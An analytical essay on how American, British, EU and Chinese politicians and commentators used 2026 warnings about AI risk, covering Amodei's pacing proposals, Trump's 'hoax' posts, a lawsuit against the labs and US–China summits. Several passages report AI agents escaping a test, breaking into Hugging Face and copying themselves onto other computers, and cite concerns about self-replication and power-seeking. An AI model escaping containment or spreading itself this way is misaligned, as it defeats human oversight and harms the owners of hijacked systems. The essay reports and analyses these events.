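Some listeners heard a threat in Hubinger's statement about what the technology of his employer, Anthropic, might do. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport treated it as something close to a declaration of intent. Hubinger had meant to support a critic of the company, but his own critics' anger is understandable, because he was describing a danger that his employer was helping to create.

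### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei had already said in June that governments should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

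He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with governments' help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

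Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that in 2026, by contrast, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

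Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument in 2024, when he wanted the United States to build up a lead that it could later use to work on safety. Amodei thought the time had come to use it. How far American companies could slow down depended on how far behind the Chinese labs were, so a reader who thought they were only weeks behind could accept everything Amodei wrote about the dangers of AI and still oppose him.

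Other AI leaders responded the same day. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the essay appeared at 10 a.m., Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the pause letter of March 2023.

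Altman's agreement included one promise, that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces the post. In another post he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination. None of the heads of the frontier labs said how slow the pace should be, though endorsing a slower pace went further than the one-sentence statement about extinction they had endorsed in 2023, which required no action from them.

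### What members of Congress did with the warnings

Members of Congress began responding before Amodei published. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* collects their statements from the day after Coxon resigned. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, renewed his campaign for an AI "kill switch". Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, hoped the warnings would persuade his colleagues to regulate AI broadly and quickly.

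Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had already proposed a moratorium on new data centres and a ban on superintelligence. He invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas and one of the loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

| Who | What they took from the warnings | Remedy | Missing from the quoted remarks |
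|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | AI's "extraordinary dangers" | A ban on superintelligence and a halt to new data centres | Amodei wanted AI training to continue |
| Murphy | A "blind race" between companies | None stated | Hubinger called the risk from existing models low |
| Lieu | The insiders' alarm | A "kill switch" | How to stop copies that have already spread |
| Beyer | "Warnings like these" | Broad, swift regulation | Which rules |
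| Cruz | "Dangerous and frightening" risks | Guardrails, while racing China | Whether the guardrails could slow American companies |
| Trump | AI "destroying Humanity", which he called a hoax | A strong president and a continued lead over China | The July attacks; Amodei's own wish to keep the lead |
| Sacks | The chief executives' wish to slow down | Companies should slow down without waiting for government | Rivals might not follow |

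Sanders and Lieu had chosen their remedies before Coxon resigned. It is reasonable for legislators to bring out a bill they have already prepared when people start to pay attention. But Coxon and Hubinger had not endorsed either policy, and the kill switch needed a separate defence, because switching off the original would not be enough if an agent had copied itself onto other people's computers.

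Cruz's reaction was perhaps the most informative, because it went against what his side usually wanted. He stresses the race with China, so he had little to gain by admitting that the technology is frightening. But "guardrails" can mean anything from a voluntary code to a licence, so he had conceded very little until he named a specific one.

### Trump, Vance and the "sick conspiracy"

On Monday 14 September, President Trump rejected the warnings in a series of posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax. He suggested that the people now asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too. He wrote that the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China.

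Trump also wrote in the posts that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Edelson (2026) quotes him in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* as saying that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over the companies, and that his administration had stopped people like Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things. So Trump agreed that AI companies might do harm and that someone had to be able to stop them. He wanted the president to decide when to do so, whereas Amodei and most of the Democrats wanted rules that would bind whoever was in office.

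Trump and his vice-president also gave incompatible accounts of the companies' motives. Trump suggested that regulation would ruin the companies, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". On the same day, J. D. Vance suggested that it would secretly help them, telling reporters that he found it "a little bit weird" for so many frontier labs to beg for regulation, and that it felt like a "Trojan horse". *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reports both Vance's remarks and Trump's view that the United States should not "kill the Golden Goose".

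Trump relied more on the argument that the United States was in a race with China. He said that the attack on AI had begun only because the United States was ahead, and he was due to receive the Chinese president that week. Amodei had written that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead. Trump's posts, which presented any restraint as a gift to China, did not mention this.

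He ended one post with a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers". Coxon had leaked nothing, but employees deciding whether to speak could reasonably worry that he would attack them next. Accusations of alarmism had already made some climate scientists more cautious in public, and an AI researcher who expects the president to call him a traitor has a stronger reason to keep quiet.

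Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who also thought the dangers were exaggerated, was recording a podcast that Monday when Trump called. Huang put him on speaker, and they agreed that there was too much alarm. Huang had a financial interest, since a slowdown would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Stocks fell that morning for the same reason.

### A distraction, or a bid for power

Critics who disliked Trump also distrusted the warnings. Natasha Lennard, writing in The Intercept on 14 September, called the talk of apocalypse a distraction, as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others had done in 2023. Some of that week's news coverage fits this view. News organisations that could have reported on power bills or lost jobs reported on extinction instead, and their stories centred on the heads of the frontier labs.

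Americans were angry about data centres and jobs months before most of them had heard of Coxon, and this anger helped his warning spread. Sanders wanted both a halt to data centres and a ban on superintelligence. He, at least, used present and future harms to support each other. This may not last. A law against superintelligence could pass without changing anything for people who live beside a data centre, and legislators might then feel that they had dealt with AI.

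Some conservatives thought the companies wanted power. David Sacks, who had left the Trump administration, repeated his 2025 accusation but added a way to test it. Berkowitz reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else an "election-season psyop". In November the Blaze, a conservative outlet founded by Glenn Beck, published criticism that also treated the warnings as a bid for power. Beck had signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

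Unlike most accusations about motive, Sacks's dare includes a test. If a company slowed down alone, even though it lost a lot by doing so, that would be good evidence of its sincerity. Carrying on would prove less than Sacks supposed, because a frightened lab and a cynical one could both say that a less careful rival would take the lead if they slowed down.

Marc Andreessen's 2023 accusation of a cartel was now easier to support. Competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products may well break competition law, which may be part of what Amodei meant when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". He also wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that held every company to the same speed would preserve their current order, with Anthropic near the front, while a rule that applied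 only to the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up. Which of these rules the leading labs lobby for would therefore help show whether they are seeking protection.

### Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic had filed in June to sell shares to the public, and by September the listing was weeks away and could value the company at $2 trillion. Critics saw the listing as a motive for the warnings and revived the 2023 argument that such warnings work as advertising. *Axios* found that many people read Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate marketing.

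Coxon's case fits poorly with the theory that such warnings are marketing. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before employees receive their first shares, so he gave up a large sum and had, as he put it, nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from harm to Anthropic, but he had accused both companies equally.

Hubinger and Amodei still worked for Anthropic, so the theory applies to them more naturally. But the risk to the sale counts against it. Amodei asked for slower development just as investors were valuing future growth, and he invited legislation that might reduce that growth further. In an interview recorded the day before Amodei's essay appeared and released the same day as the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better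 as a private company. Neither man was sacrificing his business, though. Berkowitz described the choice as between historic riches and "slightly less historic riches", and suggested that a voluntary slowdown might be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules.

A listing also gives a company a legal reason to warn, because American law makes companies tell investors about serious risks and shareholders can sue a company that hid one. An executive might publish the same warning because he fears a catastrophe, wants to look formidable or is following his lawyers' advice. The timing of the listing is good evidence that Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but it is very little help in explaining why any particular employee spoke.

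### The midterm campaign and the lawsuit

The warnings came eight weeks before the elections of 3 November, which decided control of Congress. Trump had made AI a campaign subject before Coxon resigned. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay 'backwards and poor'* (2026) reports that on 31 August he said communities had no reason to refuse data centres except wanting to stay backwards and poor. Many of the communities that refused them had voted for him.

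After Amodei's essay, Democrats used the AI companies' warnings against the president. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, called the essay "an admission" that the country was driving down a dark, wet road with its headlights off, and said that Trump had nodded off at the wheel. Emanuel turned Amodei's warning into a political narrative by blaming Trump, which Amodei had not done. Some legislators urged Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, to keep members in Washington and pass legislation.

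Money came from both sides, through Leading the Future and its rival, Public First. By that autumn, OpenAI's Altman had endorsed a slower pace, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to found Leading the Future, which opposed many of the people who wanted to require a slower pace. Brockman could answer that he objected to a patchwork of state laws and not to all limits. Voters had no simple way to tell those two positions apart, or to separate worries about extinction from worries about electricity bills. A candidate who opposed a local data centre could win votes from people who feared superintelligence as well as from people who thought it was nonsense.

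On 12 November, nine days after the vote, Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of Musk's company SpaceX in San Francisco. The nonprofits asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that they relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

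Political critics had treated those statements as advertising, but the lawsuit used them as something like a confession, because a company that says its product might kill everyone cannot easily claim that it didn't know. This is also appropriation, since Amodei and Altman wanted development to continue, but it has a strong justification because courts regularly hold people to what they have said about a danger, whether or not they like the consequences. The judge still has to decide whether continuing despite a danger is an unfair business practice, and whether a state court is the right body to stop an industry.

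The case also gives AI executives a reason to keep quiet about catastrophe, because open warnings give a lab's opponents more to quote. If the plaintiffs win on the strength of such statements, lawyers at every AI company will advise executives to stop making them. Meta's presence among the defendants weakens this incentive, because the company was sued even though Zuckerberg had complained about talk of doom.

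### Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's limits

Amodei (2026) responded to the demand for a halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits were great, and he believed that people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

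He also objected that people talked as if building AI meant rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought the chance depended on how carefully developers trained and tested their models, and on what governments required. This is a useful correction to the debate that followed Hubinger's post, because any figure like "more than 10%" includes a guess about what people will do as well as a judgment about the technology. Someone who expects good laws next year can honestly give a lower number than a colleague who knows just as much about the technology but doesn't expect those laws.

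The correction suits Amodei too, because it makes careful companies that build AI part of the solution. He admitted that while leading gives a company more influence on its rivals' safety practices, it also speeds up the whole field. He thought Anthropic's record justified the strategy overall. Coxon, however, had concluded that Anthropic joined the race because it wanted to be first.

The essay was much more specific about remedies than the warnings of September. Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most capable models. Anthropic had asked California for a weaker bill in 2024 and supported a disclosure law in 2025. By 2026 it wanted the government to limit how fast the company could work. Each position was stricter than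 the one before, which is hard to explain as flattery of an administration that opposed such rules.

The administration had also shifted its position slightly, at least on paper. Amodei noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents. Officials were preparing for a danger that the president called a hoax, and their preparations are probably a better guide to what they believe.

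On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

The two companies that Coxon had accused were now asking for limits on their own work, and their official position was a softer version of his complaint that they were racing. The proposals left the hardest decisions open. The labs would have to agree on a measure that none of them could manipulate, someone else would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, and companies that had not signed would have to accept the result. Brockman's name on the document made it harder for the industry's allies to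 dismiss such limits as an idea from frightened outsiders, but Congress had not enacted them.

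## Britain, the European Union and China: how governments outside the United States used the warnings

Most of the best-known warnings about AI came from people working in North America, many of them for American companies. Other governments had to respond to a technology built largely elsewhere. Britain cited the warnings to claim a leading role in AI safety, and the European Union cited them to promote a law it had already drafted. Chinese officials and Party writers cited them to argue for global rules and against American export controls.

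### Britain: from "existential threats" to security

In March 2023 the British government published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators and pass no new law for the time being. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street. The official record listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. All three signed the extinction statement that appeared six days later. Sunak responded that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and in June he told a technology conference that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

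Rishi Sunak put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge of a £100 million government taskforce on advanced AI. In April 2023 Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* asking companies to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI".

Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full in a speech on 26 October 2023. He told his audience that they did not need to lose sleep over the risk, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He was fairer to the dissenters than António Guterres, who had cited the same statement in June without mentioning them. Sunak then proposed a remedy that was not in the statement. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, since the companies were otherwise "marking their own homework".

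The extinction statement proposed no policy, so Sunak did not contradict it. But several of its most prominent signatories wanted binding rules, and Sunak used their warnings to justify research and voluntary testing. His argument that governments did not yet understand AI well enough to write laws for it has some merit, since early rules could easily have used the wrong measure of danger. The argument also suited his government, which wanted AI companies to invest in Britain.

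The following week Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not mention extinction. On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. They also commissioned a scientific report on the risks, with Yoshua Bengio as chair.

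More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals had signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that the summit was closed, preoccupied with remote existential risks, and left out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether losing his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for an elderly patient.

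The promise of testing was hard to enforce. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of the leading companies had still not given the British institute access to models before release. Later that year the institute examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, by agreement with the companies. Britain had built one of the world's most capable government teams for testing AI, but it had no power to stop a release.

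The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and won the July 2024 election, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to create them. In January 2025 the government published a plan to speed up the use of AI and the building of data centres. In February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

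Many commentators took the new name as a retreat from safety. The institute's work on catastrophic risk changed less than they thought, because weapons and cyberattacks had always been central to it, and in July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Kyle did remove bias from the institute's work. This partly fits the distraction thesis, because a government body set up in response to warnings of catastrophe kept its work on catastrophe and gave up work on a present harm. But British equality and data protection regulators were still responsible for discrimination, and the Trump administration's hostility to work on bias is at least as likely to explain the change.

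### The European Union: one source, two purposes

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 and attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She then called the EU's AI Act "a blueprint for the whole world" and asked Parliament and the member states to adopt it as soon as possible.

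The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement. The draft mainly addressed other dangers, such as unfair decisions about jobs and loans, and included no special rules for general-purpose models. Von der Leyen was therefore using a warning about extinction to speed up a law that would have done little to prevent it. Some of her other proposals fit the warning better, including a scientific body like the IPCC to assess AI's risks and benefits. In the same speech she offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers to train their own models.

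Legislators eventually added rules for powerful models. Under the final Act, the developer of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations must normally assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The extinction statement probably did not lead to these rules. Parliament had started drafting rules for such models after ChatGPT appeared, and two months after von der Leyen's speech, France, Germany and Italy were still arguing for voluntary codes. France and Germany each had a promising AI start-up to protect.

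In May 2025 von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that when the existing budget was negotiated, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that "now we expect this to happen already next year". She was arguing for a more flexible budget that could pay for new technology.

When researchers asked the Commission for its evidence, it pointed to material that included essays and remarks by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang. In November dozens of scientists signed an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. They objected that she had presented company marketing as a scientific finding.

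AI improved so much over the following year that her forecast no longer looks far-fetched. The scientists' complaint about its source was still fair, because nobody could check the executives' reasoning and she hadn't told her audience whose forecast it was. To argue for investment in 2025, she relied on some of the same heads of AI companies she had partly relied on to argue for restraint in 2023.

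By then the Commission was more worried about falling behind in AI. In February 2025 it dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment. In November it proposed to delay the Act's strictest rules, on uses such as hiring, credit and policing, by up to 16 months. The duties for the most powerful models had already taken effect in August, with a code of practice that names loss of control as a risk developers must assess. As in Britain, the retreat mostly affected rules about present harms. European industry had lobbied hardest against those rules, which covered many more companies than the duties for the most powerful models.

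The Commission returned to the subject in September 2026, in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission called for global rules ahead of Trump's meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, later that month. The EU was not part of that meeting, though it could offer the most detailed AI law in the world as a model.

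### China and "human control"

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which included the principle that AI should always remain under human control. Chinese diplomats have repeated the phrase ever since, so its use in 2026 does not show that they were reacting to that year's warnings. According to an article on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, China presents itself in the initiative as a defender of global AI security, a promoter of multilateral rules and an opponent of "technological blockades", which in practice means American limits on chip exports.

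In July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China also launched an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary by China's state news agency, Xinhua, quotes him as saying that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. The commentator calls for laws, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "safe and controllable", and gives at least as much space to growth, open-source development and help for poorer countries.

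In China, "control" of AI can also refer to the Communist Party's political control. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that the country's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve that control. An official who wants AI to stay under human control may be thinking of machines that resist their operators, citizens who use AI to organise, or both.

*AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, describes an essay on the dangers of AI by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin. Chen published it on 13 September, five days after Coxon resigned. According to Thorbecke, Chen worried most that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" would undermine social stability. Cyberattacks and the theft of personal data came second, and he did not mention human extinction. Thorbecke adds that China had dismissed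 the American warnings as "fearmongering".

### Chinese scientists' own warnings

Some Chinese scientists had been giving much the same warning as Hinton and Bengio. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed the 2023 extinction statement. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, joined Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in a statement from Beijing. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

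In January 2026, *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026), in which Peng Fei, a commentator for the paper, interviews Zeng. Zeng doubts that the usual way of teaching a model human values, in which people rate its answers, will work on a superintelligence. He thinks a safer system would have to develop moral intuition and empathy of its own. He says that an arms race would do incalculable harm and that the world needs an international body with real power to coordinate safety. He would rather slow down a little and lay solid foundations than rush humanity into a danger from which it could not recover.

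In the interview, Peng remarks that some developed countries are developing superintelligence at full speed. Zeng answers that governments with advanced technology have the greatest duty to prevent reckless development, and recommends China's 2023 initiative to the world. In Peng and Zeng, a scientist's call for caution thus appears within a few sentences of an endorsement of official diplomacy. Zeng may sincerely believe both, and may also know that the endorsement makes the call for caution easier to publish. China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), in February with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". The editors introduced it by citing the October 2025 statement against superintelligence.

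### How Chinese commentators read the American warnings

Other Party publications were promoting AI at the same time. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), published in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government research academy, presents AI as a strategic opportunity that China must seize. A month later, the sister journal *Hongqi Wengao* published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays including one by Yang Jianlei that treats panic about machines replacing people as a failure to understand the technology. Yang considers AI a tool with no will or moral responsibility of its own, and fears that confusion about this could lead to strategic misjudgements.

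OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face made that position harder to hold. Within days, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong explains how the agents escaped from their test and compares them to a pupil who climbs out of the examination hall to search the teacher's office for the answers. The commentary then cites experts on both sides of whether AI could really escape human control. Hinton, who puts the probability at 10 to 20%, and Elon Musk see a danger, while Yann LeCun disagrees and thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines.

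Many American politicians have been less careful to mention dissent. But Zhong describes Hinton's figure as the chance that AI gets completely out of control, whereas Hinton has generally used it for the chance of extinction. Zhong also argues, as none of these experts had, that the EU regulates so strictly that it holds back innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. Zhong cites the Hugging Face attack as proof.

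The criticism of American policy is reasonable, because no federal law required OpenAI to contain its agents. But one incident at one company is weak evidence of whether Chinese laboratories contain their agents any better, and Zhong does not compare them. Zhong also recommends both open-source development and permanent human control, but does not discuss how anyone would control a dangerous model after its developer publishes it.

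Chinese media quickly reported the September resignations. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a *Global Times* report of 10 September about the three Anthropic researchers. The newspaper, known for its nationalism, used "doomsday warning" in its headline but said the researchers were not describing an imminent threat.

Some commentators, including in China Tech Bite in October, interpreted the American warnings as commercial or strategic manoeuvres. The suspicion was not unique to China, since J. D. Vance had called the same appeals a "Trojan horse". But Chinese readers had an extra reason for it, because Amodei wanted American companies to slow down by no more than their lead over China, and Anthropic had lobbied for tighter controls on the chips that Chinese laboratories need. A Chinese reader could conclude that the danger was a pretext for staying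 ahead. That conclusion is based on Amodei's remedy and does not address his evidence. Zeng, who had no interest in preserving an American lead, shared the fear.

A Chinese commentary translated by the newsletter Sinocism uses United Nations warnings in the same way. The commentator first quotes Guterres on the dangers of AI and cites a July 2026 report by the UN's scientific panel, which found enormous risks in rapid, unregulated deployment. The commentator then adds an accusation of their own, that "certain countries" are turning governance into a tool for keeping their competitive advantage.

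### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

On 16 November *Qiushi* published a much stronger warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), by Qing Yuan (2026), probably a pseudonym. Among the risks that cross borders, Qing Yuan lists deepfakes of politicians, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. More alarming still, Qing Yuan writes, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and risks that threaten human survival might even appear.

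This passage contains a factual claim and a judgement of harm, but its only indication of probability is "might". Qing Yuan names no scientist, study or incident, though the sentence about models escaping constraints may refer to the Hugging Face attack, which *Qiushi*'s website had covered in July.

Qing Yuan's remedies are these:

- developing tools to detect risks, trace vulnerabilities and identify deepfakes, and sharing them as open source;
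- laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control;
- safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, along with room for industry to experiment;
- computing power and training for developing countries;
- cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

Qing Yuan does not propose a pause, a slower pace or a limit on self-improving systems, although Zeng wrote in *People's Daily* ten months earlier that he recommended slowing down a little. Red lines could in principle stop a dangerous project, but Qing Yuan does not say where to draw them. Beginning with easy subjects is a sensible way to build trust between rivals, but it means governments would reach the threat to human survival last.

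Qing Yuan blames part of the problem on "certain countries" that treat AI as a security matter, impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the UN. According to the essay, these actions hinder cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. American officials could answer that they restrict chips because advanced AI is dangerous. Each government can thus cite the dangers of AI to defend its position on chips.

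On 27 November the journal's website reissued the essay in two parts. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) contains the challenges, including the sentence on human survival, word for word. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) contains the remedies. Anyone who reads only the first part sees the warning but not the remedies that leave room for industry. The reissue shows that the editors were comfortable with the sentence on human survival eleven days after it first appeared.

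### Rival readings of the essay

A writer on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, collected reactions to the essay within a week. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

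Both readings can be right. The idea was already circulating among Chinese officials. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework that mentioned AI replicating itself, seeking power and trying to take control from people. Few politicians read technical frameworks, but Party members study *Qiushi* to learn which ideas are acceptable. Publication there makes it safer for other officials to discuss the subject, without committing the government to anything. Six months earlier, the journal had printed Yu's case for seizing the opportunity.

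The translation is also disputed. Some Chinese readers, jacquesthibs reports, take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, which could simply mean rapid progress. The usual Chinese term for I. J. Good's idea of machines that design ever better machines is 智能爆炸, literally "intelligence explosion". The context still favours Good's meaning, because Qing Yuan has just described advanced agents as continuing to evolve on their own and goes on to discuss goals that diverge from human ones. But ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that Chinese researchers do not all picture the rapid, software-driven loop of self-improvement that people in Silicon Valley expect.

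Chinese companies speak openly of building systems that improve themselves. The Beijing company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If the Party leadership had adopted Qing Yuan's fear as policy, it would probably put some pressure on companies over these plans, but Qing Yuan doesn't ask for any.

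The essay came out three days before Xi met Trump, and could also have been meant to strengthen Xi's position as the more responsible leader. The date alone is weak evidence of this, however, because *Qiushi* appears on the 1st and 16th of every month.

### The meetings in Washington and Shenzhen

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, ten days after Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi as saying in his opening remarks that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Altman, Huang, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the state dinner.

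The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes these as useful steps rather than major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further exchange in November. The two sides can use an incident channel without agreeing on whether AI could cause human extinction. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid from an American server, both governments would want to establish quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

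The White House also said that both sides had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry was more guarded, saying that it respected the change and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Qing Yuan's essay, seven weeks later, uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout.

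The new name could make expert warnings harder to follow, because many of them concern only what researchers call superintelligence. If officials use the word for every chatbot, a proposal to prohibit superintelligence sounds like a proposal to prohibit all AI, and a promise to control superintelligence could mean almost anything.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Pacific Rim countries. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports their different positions. The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant.

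Trump took no formal questions in China (Ordoñez, 2026, *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*). At the White House on 20 November, he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what they would be. He said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". A president can consistently want guardrails with one rival and reject a global regulator.

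The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was slightly more specific. He listed among the trip's major achievements an agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this would work. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had already affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers more kinds of decision, but "involve" is weaker than "control", since a soldier who approves an AI's list of targets in a few seconds is still involved in the decision.

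The Chinese foreign ministry's record of the meeting is short and adds little about AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) emphasizes an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", along with trade and drug enforcement. The phrase "joint guardrails" therefore rests on Trump's account.

### Did both governments listen to the same experts?

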